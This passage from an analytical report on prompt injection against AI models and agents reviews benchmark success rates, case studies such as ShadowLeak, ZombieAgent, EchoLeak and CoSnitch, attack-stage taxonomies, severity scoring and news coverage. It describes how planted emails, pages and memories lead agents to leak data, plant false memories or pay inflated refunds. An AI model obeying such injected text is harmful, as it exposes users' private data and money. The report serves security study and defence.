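Real tries are not independent. An attacker learns from failures, which can make later tries more likely to succeed. But a model that detects a trick once will probably detect it again, and some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In those cases, further tries help less than the formula predicts.

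Figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, show how large this effect can be. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 percent. If the attempts had been independent, that chance would have passed 78 percent by the eighth attempt and reached practically 100 percent by the 200th. Some of the tests were probably easy to break, while others withstood everything the attacker tried. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attempts failed.

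The competition results support this. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, an average of 324 per scenario. If each attempt had had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success and participants had spread their attempts evenly, they would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke 13. The 39 percent in the example therefore shows how quickly small risks can grow over repeated attempts, but it does not predict the rate for any real model.

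### Results from late 2026

Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times, and AI companies now use the collected attacks to test new models. OpenAI and Anthropic both report the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Test | What the figure counts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red's indirect injections | Attempts | 3.77% |
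| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red's indirect injections | Attempts | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's collected attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's collected attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's collected attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's collected attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 2.0% |
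| Claude Opus 5 | Attacks on a browser agent | Scenarios | 0% of 129 |

According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resisted 99.99 percent of direct injection attempts. It also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's attacks, so the improvement extends beyond the attacker that OpenAI trains its models against.

However, GPT-6 Astra does seem weaker against Gray Swan's attacks than against GPT-Red's. Fifteen independent tries with a 0.21 percent chance each would succeed at least once only about 3 percent of the time, well below 8.5 percent. The scenarios also differed, which may explain part of the gap.

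The Decoder reports the results for Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic's 24 July *System Card* (2026) for the model. They look better than OpenAI's, but the two companies may have used different selections of attacks and different safeguards. In September, Anthropic called Claude Fable 5.1 its most robust model yet on the Gray Swan benchmark. In the prompt injection tests for that release, Claude Opus 4.8 could answer some requests, as it does in Anthropic's products, so the results are for a combination of the two models.

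Progress has been uneven across tests. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, argues that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections, and that Anthropic had reported this quietly under a reassuring headline. Both can be true, because a model can improve on one benchmark and get worse on others. The Simula researchers found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

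### How the test changes the result

Models still differ greatly in how often attacks succeed against them. In November 2026, *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026) tested Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection, and ten models from other developers. Each attack placed the same message, written as if it came from the user, in a tool's output. On one set of tasks, the attack succeeded in 3.1 percent of attempts against Beam, 43.4 percent against Inkling 1T, and none of 949 attempts against Kimi K3.

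The researchers then gave Inkling 1T a short written policy to treat tool output as data and ignore any instructions in it, which reduced the rate to 1.1 percent. That is a large improvement for a few sentences, but they tested the policy against the same attack, and a real attacker could have changed the message.

Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, could adapt its injections to Beam and make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts rarely worked, but Shade found a successful attack in most scenarios. Beam therefore looks much more secure when tested with the fixed message than when tested against a persistent attacker.

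A low attack success rate can also mean that a model does very little. Another model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, followed few injections, but on one set of tasks it completed only about 22 percent of the user's requests even when nobody attacked it. A useful test therefore has to measure both whether a model resists attacks and whether it finishes its ordinary work.

The software around the model matters too. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent program that can work with different models, on a real machine with working test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The paper reported in May 2026 that 10.7 to 29.6 percent of 169 attacks succeeded, depending on which of five recent models OpenClaw used.

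All 15 attacks through group chats succeeded against every model. They accounted for 15 of the about 18 attacks that succeeded against the most resistant model. Anyone in the group could address the agent, and it trusted people without checking who they were. Better training might help, but so would software that distinguishes the owner's messages from everyone else's.

### Can prompt injection be solved?

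In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. The company aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive, but acknowledged that the nature of the problem made firm guarantees difficult. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and a contributor to OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, expressed a similar view in June 2026. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fogel considers the problem architectural because nothing inside a model reliably separates trusted from untrusted text, which is much the same reason David C gives.

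Claude Opus 5 is the best evidence for a more hopeful view, and The Decoder suggested that it might have solved the problem for browser agents. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is impressive, but if attacks really worked in 2.3 percent of such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successes about one time in 20. More tests could reduce that uncertainty, but only for the kinds of attack they include.

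*BEYOND INSTRUCTION OVERRIDE* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of attack that most benchmarks leave out. The attacker interferes with the task the agent is already doing instead of giving it a new one. In one of the paper's 90 cases, an agent handles a customer's refund request, and its user has told it to rely on the shop's order record. The record allows $899.99. The customer's evidence includes a false claim that raises the amount to $1,074.99, for example that company policy adds the cost of a repair.

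One defence detects suspicious text and removes it before the agent acts. Against this defence, attacks that told the agent what result to produce succeeded in 2.4 percent of attempts, while attacks that made a false claim about the current situation succeeded in 12.1 percent. Another defence, which restricts the tools the agent may use, lowered the overall success rate only from 17.0 to 15.4 percent, because the agent needed the refund tool anyway and the attacker had changed only the amount.

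Zhang and colleagues count these false claims as prompt injection because the buyer has no authority to decide the refund. Under the definition used here, some are closer to the fake camera reviews because they contain no instruction. The five models they tested were older than those with the best results in 2026. Their experiment shows that a good score on ordinary injections is not enough to rule out that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 would pay the larger refund, but it does not show that either would.

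The success rate of GPT-Red's indirect injections nevertheless fell by a factor of about 18 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. These rates also apply only when an attack is present, and known injections on the open web are rare, so any one request for a chatbot to summarise an ordinary page probably carries very little risk.

An attacker can make up for a low success rate by sending more messages. If a text worked in 0.21 percent of cases and reached a million assistants, it would succeed about 2,100 times. Many of those assistants would have nothing worth stealing, and the company might notice the attack and block it. But the example shows why OpenAI's forecast remains reasonable even though its models have improved so much. No published test result offers a guarantee like the one that parameterised queries provide against SQL injection.

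The remaining failures matter more when the assistant can spend money or delete files. Fogel recommends limiting what an agent can do after an injection succeeds, with fast monitoring, automatic ways to stop the agent, and login credentials that expire quickly. Such limits need careful design. Fogel said that lists of approved commands made some attacks easier because the agent already had permission to run everything the attack required.

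Zhao and colleagues tested one version of this approach on OpenClaw with the model GPT-5.3-Codex. A filter checked incoming text, and a separate program decided whether to allow each action, block it or ask a person. Together they stopped every attack in the test before it reached its goal. They also interrupted 1 percent of 899 actions during ordinary work, which seems a small disruption. But Zhao and colleagues built the defence around their own set of attacks and do not claim it would protect other systems equally well.

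## How the cases compare in reproduction and classification

Gray Swan's competition and GPT-Red produced thousands of measured attempts. Most of the earlier cases rest only on one team's demonstration or on a criminal campaign that security companies observed from outside. In the table, "none known" means nobody has reported the attack in the wild, though someone may have used it.

| Case | What the attacker controlled | What the victim had to do | Result | Who reproduced or confirmed it | Use in the wild | Repair |
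|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat sidebar, 2023 | A web page | Chat with the page open | False answers, phishing links | Greshake and colleagues; Rehberger showed a similar attack | None known | Microsoft has since replaced the product |
| ChatGPT search, 2024 | A review site | Ask about a product | A biased review | *The Guardian* only | None known | Unclear |
| AMOS conversations, 2025 | Shared ChatGPT and Grok pages | Paste a command and enter a password | Infostealer | Huntress; Kaspersky saw a similar attack | Yes | Google suspended advertisers |
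| Claude pages, 2026 | Shared conversations and Artifacts | Paste a command or download a program | Infostealer or SectopRAT | Trend Micro, Huntress and others | Yes | Anthropic removed pages |
| ChatGPhish, 2026 | A web page | Request a summary, click and enter a password | Phishing | Permiso only | None known | Unclear |
| ShadowLeak, 2025 | An email | Ask Deep Research to read the mail | Stolen personal data | Radware; OpenAI acknowledged it | None known | Yes |
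| ZombieAgent, 2025 | An email or file | Ask ChatGPT to use Gmail or read the file | Stolen data, altered memory | Radware and Bugcrowd | None known | Yes |
| Gemini attacks, 2025 | An invitation or phone message | Ask Gemini to read it, then reply | Opened windows, streamed video | The researchers and Google | None known | Yes, twice |
| Website chatbots, 2024 to 2025 | A review or forged chat history | Ask a question, or nothing | Revealed instructions, misused tools | Kaya and colleagues; two plugin makers responded with changes | None known | One of eight makers fixed forged histories |
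| Instagram, 2026 | A request to Meta's assistant | Nothing | Account takeover | Meta | Yes | Meta switched off the tool |

No case in the table has a known CVE number, although Ahmeti's earlier finding about Copilot does.

### Which findings have outside support

In every case with known victims, the criminals published their own pages on a chatbot's website or, on Instagram, made a request that Meta's software should have refused. None of them used indirect prompt injection. People have planted real injections in websites, CVs and court filings, but nobody has shown that anyone used one to steal from a chatbot's user.

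Criminals may not have needed anything more difficult than an advert and plausible instructions. But some attacks are also easier for victims to notice. Someone whose cryptocurrency wallet has been emptied knows that something happened, whereas ShadowLeak left no trace on the victim's computer.

Several security companies observed the malware campaigns through different customers, so those findings do not depend on a single source. Demonstrations on a company's private servers are harder to check, but Bugcrowd reproduced ZombieAgent, and Google repeated the calendar attacks while testing its fix. The Bing Chat finding has support too. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists a June 2023 demonstration by Johann Rehberger in which a web page also got the chatbot to leak data.

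No one but the discoverers has published confirmation of *The Guardian*'s camera test, ChatGPhish or Radware's imitation shop. All three are believable because they resemble attacks that other people have confirmed, but outsiders' only evidence is the discoverers' descriptions and screenshots.

Outside parties usually confirm only that an attack can work. Bugcrowd's test supports the existence of ZombieAgent but not Radware's 100 percent success rate, and nobody besides Radware has published a success rate for ShadowLeak either.

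Reports also become harder to check over time. A researcher who doubts an old report about a desktop program can install the old version and test it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot run on their makers' servers, so once a company fixes a flaw, outside researchers can no longer test the vulnerable version.

### What the main schemes sort by

Security teams classify attacks to compare incidents and decide who should fix what. The common schemes are based on different properties, so one attack can belong in several categories or in none.

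OWASP published the 2026 edition of its ranking of risks to language model applications on 4 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection ranks first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. The other seven, in order, are risks from suppliers, poisoned data or models, uncontrolled use of resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in how a system stores and searches text as embeddings, and improper output handling. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that the categories are the same as in 2025, though eight changed position and one was renamed. OWASP has had a separate list for AI agents since December 2025.

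Prompt injection's first place reflects practitioners' opinions. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) compared those opinions with thousands of real incidents, and prompt injection would not have made the top ten by incident count alone. OWASP's explanation is that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be true, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom used injection.

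Opinion matches the incidents much more closely on sensitive information disclosure and on excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS groups them by the attacker's immediate aim, such as gaining access or stealing data. The *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, which compares several schemes, gives the ATLAS identifiers as AML.T0051 for prompt injection and AML.T0068 for disguising a prompt.

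NIST, the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of the model's life and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The 2025 edition of its taxonomy lists four goals for attacks on generative models: making the system unavailable, corrupting its output, extracting private information, and using the system for forbidden purposes.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies software weaknesses by the underlying mistake, regardless of who exploits it. CWE-77 covers command injection, in which outside text changes a command that a program runs, and CWE-74 covers injection more broadly. CWE-1427, added in 2024, covers programs that build a model's prompt from outside text without separating that text from the developer's instructions. CWE-1426 covers programs that don't properly check a generative model's output.

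### Attacks as a chain of stages

Brodt and colleagues argue that "prompt injection" has become a label for too many different attacks. They use "promptware" for text that exploits a language model to behave like malware, and they divide its work into seven stages:

1. **Initial access:** The attacker's text enters the model's input.
2. **Privilege escalation:** The text gets the model past a restriction. The paper calls this jailbreaking even when a third party wrote the text.
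3. **Reconnaissance:** The model reveals what data and tools are available.
4. **Persistence:** The text stays in the assistant's memory, or in a mailbox or document that it may read again.
5. **Command and control:** The assistant fetches new instructions from the attacker.
6. **Lateral movement:** The attack spreads to other programs, devices or people.
7. **Action on objective:** The attacker gets what they wanted, such as private data or money.

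An attack can skip stages. ZombieAgent used five stages. It arrived in an email or file, bypassed a control, stayed in ChatGPT's memory, spread by email and stole data. Brodt and colleagues also count five for the calendar invitations, three for the Bing Chat attacks and two for *The Guardian*'s test.

This helps a company that cannot keep every injection out. The company can still require the user's approval before the assistant saves a memory, or look for outgoing messages that repeat suspicious incoming ones. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an article for general readers, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) call discussions that focus on injection alone "dangerously myopic".

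Of the 36 incidents and studies that Brodt and colleagues examined, 22 reached at least four stages. These included none of the three from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. An increase is plausible because assistants gained memory and tools over that period. But three cases are weak evidence about 2023, and the researchers chose prominent examples, most of which were demonstrations.

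The number of stages also depends on judgement. An email stored in a mailbox counts as persistence for EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, but a web page that stays online until Bing Chat reads it does not. EchoLeak also counts as privilege escalation because Copilot automatically combines the attacker's email with other material it retrieved, though this is closer to normal operation than to a jailbreak. Without those two stages, EchoLeak would have two instead of four, but it would steal the same data.

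Brodt and colleagues also rate defences, and they class separate processing of instructions and data, including changed embeddings, as prevention rather than risk reduction. Zverev and colleagues found that changed embeddings stopped only some of the injections, which does not support so strong a label.

### The AMOS conversations and ChatGPhish under each scheme

The placements below are interpretations of each scheme's definitions, not official rulings.

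| Scheme | What it sorts by | AMOS conversations | ChatGPhish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's 2026 list | Risk to an application | Possibly misinformation, if the model wrote the instructions | Prompt injection and improper output handling |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's technique | Getting a user to run malicious code | Prompt injection |
| NIST's taxonomy | Stage, goal, access and knowledge | Misuse, if the attacker got the model to write the guide | Indirect prompt injection that corrupts an answer |
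| CWE | Mistake in the software | No clear match | CWE-1427, possibly CWE-1426 |
| Promptware | Stage of the attack | Outside the definition | Initial access and action on objective |

The AMOS conversations don't fit the AI classification schemes well because those schemes describe attacks on a model or the software around it, and these attackers targeted the reader. OWASP's misinformation category and NIST's misuse goal apply only if the model produced the harmful text, which nobody has established. ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks, fits better because it has an entry for persuading people to copy and paste malicious code.

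This gap can distort statistics. A company that counts only incidents in OWASP's prompt injection category would include a working copy of ChatGPhish, which has no known victims, and leave out the AMOS conversations, which infected computers.

ChatGPhish is easy to classify until the false alert appears, but none of the promptware stages describes the victim's decisions after that. CWE-1426 is only a partial match, because the planted link was valid and a program that checked only whether the output was well formed would have accepted it. Under NIST's taxonomy, one web page can serve two goals, since the phishing link corrupts an answer and the tracking image extracts private information.

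Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, objects to classifying attacks by type because the type does not identify the weak component or how long the attack lasts. ChatGPhish and ZombieAgent are both prompt injections. OpenAI could limit ChatGPhish by changing how ChatGPT displays links, but it would have to protect saved memories against ZombieAgent.

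Chu proposes seven layers, from the model up to governance, and four time spans, then sorts 116 papers into the resulting grid. Chu did the sorting alone, so another reader might place some papers differently. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that build up across several sessions. The survey excludes people's misuse of AI for phishing and malware, so the AMOS conversations don't fit this scheme either.

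### EchoLeak's two severity scores

A CVE number identifies one flaw, and the product's maker often assigns it. CVSS scores a flaw's severity using standard questions about how an attacker can exploit it and what damage could follow.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's emails and files. An attacker could email an employee instructions for Copilot. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a question, it could send out private information in the address of an image. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the information could come from the user's connected Microsoft 365 services. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.

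Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, scored EchoLeak differently. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) includes both assessments, and the table also shows Microsoft's assessment of CoSnitch, a later Copilot flaw. In all three, the attack works over a network, is not complex and requires no existing access.

| Question | EchoLeak, Microsoft | EchoLeak, US database | CoSnitch, Microsoft |
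|---|---|---|---|
| Must the victim do something? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the damage reach beyond the vulnerable component? | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High | High |
| Loss of integrity, such as altered data | Low | None | High |
| Loss of availability | None | None | High |
| Score | 9.3, critical | 7.5, high | 8.8, high |

The US database added 3.9 for ease of exploitation to 3.6 for impact and rounded the total to 7.5. Microsoft scored impact at 4.7. It also judged that the damage reached beyond the vulnerable component, so the formula multiplied the sum of its exploitation and impact scores by 1.08, which gave 9.3. That judgment accounts for most of the difference, since the US database's score would have been 8.6 if it had changed only that answer.

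Copilot's job is to look through mailboxes and files, so people can reasonably disagree about whether these are part of the vulnerable system or separate services that Copilot exposed.

Sources also differ on the CWE category. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists CWE-77, while Microsoft's current record lists CWE-74. Neither uses CWE-1427, the category written for language models.

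GCVE also includes a forecast from EPSS, a statistical model that estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In November 2026, the estimate for EchoLeak was about 7 percent, higher than for 94 percent of flaws. Microsoft had repaired its servers more than a year earlier, so any attempt to exploit the flaw should have failed.

### CoSnitch

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a chain of flaws in the consumer version of Copilot. Clicking a prepared link opened Copilot and ran the attacker's request in the victim's account. Copilot could then search connected services such as Gmail and send what it found to the attacker. Varonis also showed that a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's memory when the user asked for a summary.

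The memory attack was an indirect prompt injection. The request in the link reached Copilot as the user's own message, like the requests behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons.

Varonis, a security company, reported the CoSnitch flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 18 August 2026 as CVE-2026-24301. Varonis saw no evidence that attackers had used it. Microsoft credits three people with finding the flaw, including one of its own employees and one from Varonis. CoSnitch therefore has better outside support than ChatGPhish, although the credits do not show whether the three worked independently.

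Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS score of 8.8, which counts as "high", and Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* (2026) uses the same word. But Microsoft rated the flaw "critical" on its own severity scale, which is surprising for an attack that required a click, given Microsoft's guidelines for prompt injection.

Microsoft's score is hard to reconcile with its description of the flaw. Microsoft describes a flaw that discloses information, yet it also rated the damage to integrity and availability as high. Planting false memories could justify the integrity rating, but Varonis does not describe any attack that makes Copilot unavailable. The score would have been 6.5 if it had counted only damage to confidentiality.

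OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24301* (2026) lists the flaw as awaiting analysis by the US database, so readers had no second score to compare. It also records that a separate US government rating of the technical impact changed from partial to total on 27 August and back to partial the next day.

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped routinely adding its own severity score to flaws that the submitter had already scored (NIST, 2026). Submissions rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and NIST could not keep up even after processing a record number. The change avoids duplicate work, but it also makes a disagreement like the one over EchoLeak less likely to be noticed.

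### Why many repaired flaws have no number

CVE numbers help customers identify which programs need an update. When a company fixes a flaw on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, so the company may see little reason to publish a CVE record.

Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would assign CVE numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act. It wrote in its record for CoSnitch that it assigned the number for transparency. Because the policy covers critical flaws, the unexpected "critical" rating may be part of why CoSnitch received a number.

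ShadowLeak could steal much the same kinds of data as EchoLeak, and its lack of a CVE number does not make it less serious. CVE counts are a poor way to compare the two companies' products because they would make Microsoft look worse for publishing more CVEs.

Bug-bounty rules influence which attacks researchers report and companies investigate, and therefore which ones enter the public record. OpenAI's original 2023 rules excluded social engineering. They also excluded the content of a model's answers unless it had a verifiable effect on security, so getting ChatGPT to say something forbidden did not qualify by itself. Google's rules exclude many attacks that only make phishing possible.

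The 50 percent threshold in OpenAI's 2026 safety programme saves staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes less reliable injections that could still be useful to a thief.

The malicious shared pages would probably fall outside most bounty programmes for a different reason. The attackers used the publishing feature as any customer could, so a researcher would have only an abusive page to report. The staff who remove content and ban accounts normally handle such reports.

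### Is prompt injection an ordinary software flaw?

Treating prompt injection as an ordinary flaw has practical advantages. A numbered flaw has a company responsible for it and a public description that others can check. Coordinated disclosure also pressures the company to act before the researcher publishes.

Some parts of these attacks are ordinary software flaws. A website that runs a stranger's request without asking the user has a flaw that programmers can fix in code, although TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* calls CoSnitch "not a bug in the code".

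Brodt and colleagues argue that prompt injection differs from SQL injection because its results vary between attempts and the damage can spread through a whole application. Variation alone is a weak objection, since programmers have long treated race conditions, which cause failures only when the timing of two operations is unlucky, as ordinary flaws. The contrast in damage is also less sharp than they suggest, because some databases let an attacker who succeeds with SQL injection run commands on the server.

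A better objection is that the weakness has no complete repair. A CVE record marked as fixed may give customers too much confidence if the company has blocked only one way to exploit the weakness.

The published severity score also stays the same when an employer connects another service to Copilot, even though the connection increases the possible damage without any change to Copilot's code.

OWASP advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go. It still makes sense to assign CVE numbers to specific flaws, such as a link that runs a request automatically or an image that sends data out, because a company can fix them and others can check the fix. A language model's general tendency to follow instructions in untrusted text does not suit a CVE number, because the record would have to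 list almost every product that uses a language model, and nobody could say when to mark it as fixed.

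## How news reports described the attacks

Most chatbot users are more likely to hear about an attack from a news article than from a CVE record. The article is often based on a single security company's post, and its details can differ from the post's, as they did with the AMOS conversations.

### From a repeated search to "tricked" chatbots

Huntress repeated the victim's Google search and published its account of the infected Mac on 9 December 2025. It described the matching instructions in the Grok conversation under the heading "Replication across platforms".

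Engadget wrote in its headline that hackers had "tricked" ChatGPT, Grok and Google. The article added that Huntress had tested ChatGPT and Grok and that both "replicated the attack vector", but Huntress's post describes no such test. Engadget may have misread the post's heading about replication, which referred to copies of the guide on two websites.

The victim had opened an attacker's stored conversation, and nobody has established that ChatGPT wrote the harmful part. Readers of the Engadget article, however, could reasonably conclude that ChatGPT and Grok would give anyone malicious advice about disk space. TechRadar's *New MacOS malware exploits trusted AI and search tools* acknowledged that the attackers' method was unclear, but also called the attack "GenAI response poisoning".

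On 11 December, AppleInsider wrote that Huntress "was able to repeat the infection steps". TechRadar, citing AppleInsider, wrote that Huntress had replicated the results of other victims. In its own post, Huntress mentions repeating only the searches.

A writer for the Mac website The Eclectic Light Company repeated the victim's steps. *How online search and AI can install malware* describes clicking the ChatGPT link, running the command on a virtual Mac and entering a password, after which AMOS installed itself. This test supports Huntress's account better than articles that only summarise it.

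The writer also noticed warning signs in the malware's password request, which had the wrong wording and displayed the password as the writer typed it. A genuine request in Terminal displays nothing as the user types, so a user who knew this could have stopped before pressing Return. By contrast, Huntress had written that the attack involved "no red flags", and AppleInsider had written that there was never any sign of trouble.

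### Adverts or ordinary search results

Huntress's post allows two explanations of how people reached the conversations. It reported that the links appeared above the organic (unpaid) search results, but later described the conversations as "surfaced organically".

Other writers repeated one explanation or the other. Smith wrote in *AI Chats Are Delivering AMOS Stealer Through Google Search Results* that the conversations were ranking at the top of Google, and Sophos referred to "poisoned search results", but most news articles described adverts. The writers also gave readers different advice.

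| Account | How people reached the page | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Huntress | Manipulated search rankings | Do not run commands from unfamiliar sources |
| Kaspersky, on the fake Atlas guide | Adverts | Do not run commands that a page or chat gives you |
| Engadget | Adverts | Do not paste commands you are unsure about |
| AppleInsider | Adverts | Never follow steps in a shared chatbot conversation |
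| Malwarebytes | Adverts in the headline, either method in the text | Do not click sponsored results |
| The Eclectic Light Company | Adverts | Distrust promoted links and read the command first |

Adverts are the better-supported explanation. The Eclectic Light Company found the ChatGPT link among Google's sponsored results, which agrees with what Huntress's analyst later told IT Brew.

Skipping sponsored results, as Malwarebytes recommends, would have protected people from the adverts. If the attackers had also pushed their pages up the ordinary results, skipping the adverts would not have helped, and might have made the next link look safer. Refusing to paste the command would have worked in both cases.

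Engadget's mistake about the chatbots could do more harm because it undermines a useful precaution. Kaspersky suggests pasting an unfamiliar command into a chatbot and asking whether it is dangerous, a task that ChatGPT "typically handles" fairly well. Someone who believes ChatGPT supplied the malware has good reason to ignore this suggestion. Because a chatbot can be wrong, it is safer to give more weight to a warning than to an assurance that the command is harmless.

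### Who found the campaign first

Kaspersky published its report on the fake Atlas guide at 09:32 GMT on the same day as Huntress's post. IT Brew gives only the date of Huntress's post, so it is unclear which came first. Neither company mentioned the other. Huntress began its investigation on 5 December, but Kaspersky does not say when it discovered the guide. The two companies had found different conversations, which gave different excuses for running a command that installed the same malware.

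Later accounts made the story look newer than it was. On 15 December, six days after publishing its own report, Kaspersky (2025) announced in a press release that it had identified "a new malware campaign". Ground News' *Attackers Are Spreading Malware Through ChatGPT* (2025) credited the website Lifehacker with breaking the news that same day. Ground News is an aggregator and had grouped only two articles on the subject, so it probably credited the earlier one. Around 1 January, Kurt Knutsson still described the attacks in the present tense on Fox News, although Google had stopped showing the links that The Eclectic Light Company had found.

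Smith called the method one that "nobody saw coming", but Malwarebytes had already reported search adverts leading to fake Mac software on GitHub that installed AMOS. Exaggerating the method's novelty can matter to Mac users, because someone who thinks the trick is unique to chatbots may not recognise it on another website.

### The claim that chatbots repeat propaganda 33 percent of the time

Nobody could retest the AMOS links after Google removed them, but researchers retested a widely reported figure about Russian propaganda and got very different results.

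The figure came from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims. Its audit, *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), by McKenzie Sadeghi and Isis Blachez, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network "33 percent of the time". The network's roughly 150 websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The audit covered false content, as in the case of the fake camera reviews, rather than prompt injection.

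Sadeghi and Blachez tested chatbots on 15 false claims, using three kinds of prompt for each. An "innocent" prompt asked for the facts, a "leading" prompt assumed that the claim was true, and a "malign" prompt was meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting past its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 percent repeated the claim, 48.22 percent refuted it, and 18.22 percent did neither.

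NewsGuard's 33 percent figure does not show how often an honest question gets a false answer, because NewsGuard did not publish separate rates for the three prompt styles. A chatbot that failed every malign request and answered everything else correctly would also have had a 33 percent failure rate. Some neutral questions did get false answers, however. Four of the ten chatbots answered falsely when asked neutrally whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump.

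Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) presented the audit as an exclusive, and other outlets soon covered it. Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, by the researchers who later published the retest, mentions "dramatic headlines" in *The Washington Post*, *Forbes* and *Der Spiegel*, among others.

Some headlines misstated NewsGuard's finding. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025) combined two unrelated numbers. The network targets 49 countries, but NewsGuard did not test chatbots in all of them. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) referred to training data, but NewsGuard's opening sentence refers to "retrieved data", meaning pages that a chatbot finds when it searches. NewsGuard made this confusion more likely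 by also discussing training data later in its report. The difference matters because a company can quickly block a bad search source but cannot easily remove false claims from a model that has already learned them.

### The retest

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a research note in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four of the same chatbots: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. On 22 April 2025, they asked each chatbot 13 yes-or-no questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. They adapted five questions from NewsGuard's audit and wrote three about well-known false claims. The other five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, such as one about 13 biological laboratories in Armenia.

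| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 claims in three styles, including malign | 13 neutral yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers with links to Pravda sites | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |
| Explanation | Deliberate manipulation by the network | A lack of reliable sources on obscure subjects |

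The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots why Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Trump's social network, Truth Social, and six repeated the false claim that he had. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and none of the answers referred to a Pravda site, according to an appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025). A writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) also tried the Truth Social and effigy claims on ChatGPT and Copilot. Both chatbots called the claims false, though the writer described this quick test as anecdotal.

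The scoring also made a difference. In the retest, about ten answers linked to Pravda sites and presented the claim as a matter of "conflicting reports". NewsGuard might have scored these as failures. Even if every answer with a Pravda link counted as a failure, the total would be at most 51, or 12 percent. The exact effect of the scoring is unknown because other answers may have been ambiguous without linking to Pravda.

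The two teams' results are much closer for links to Pravda sites, at 12 and 8 percent of answers. Links are also better evidence of the network's influence than repeated claims, because the network copies its stories from elsewhere and a chatbot can repeat one without drawing on a Pravda page. NewsGuard itself pointed out that blocking the Pravda sites would not keep the claims out of chatbots' answers.

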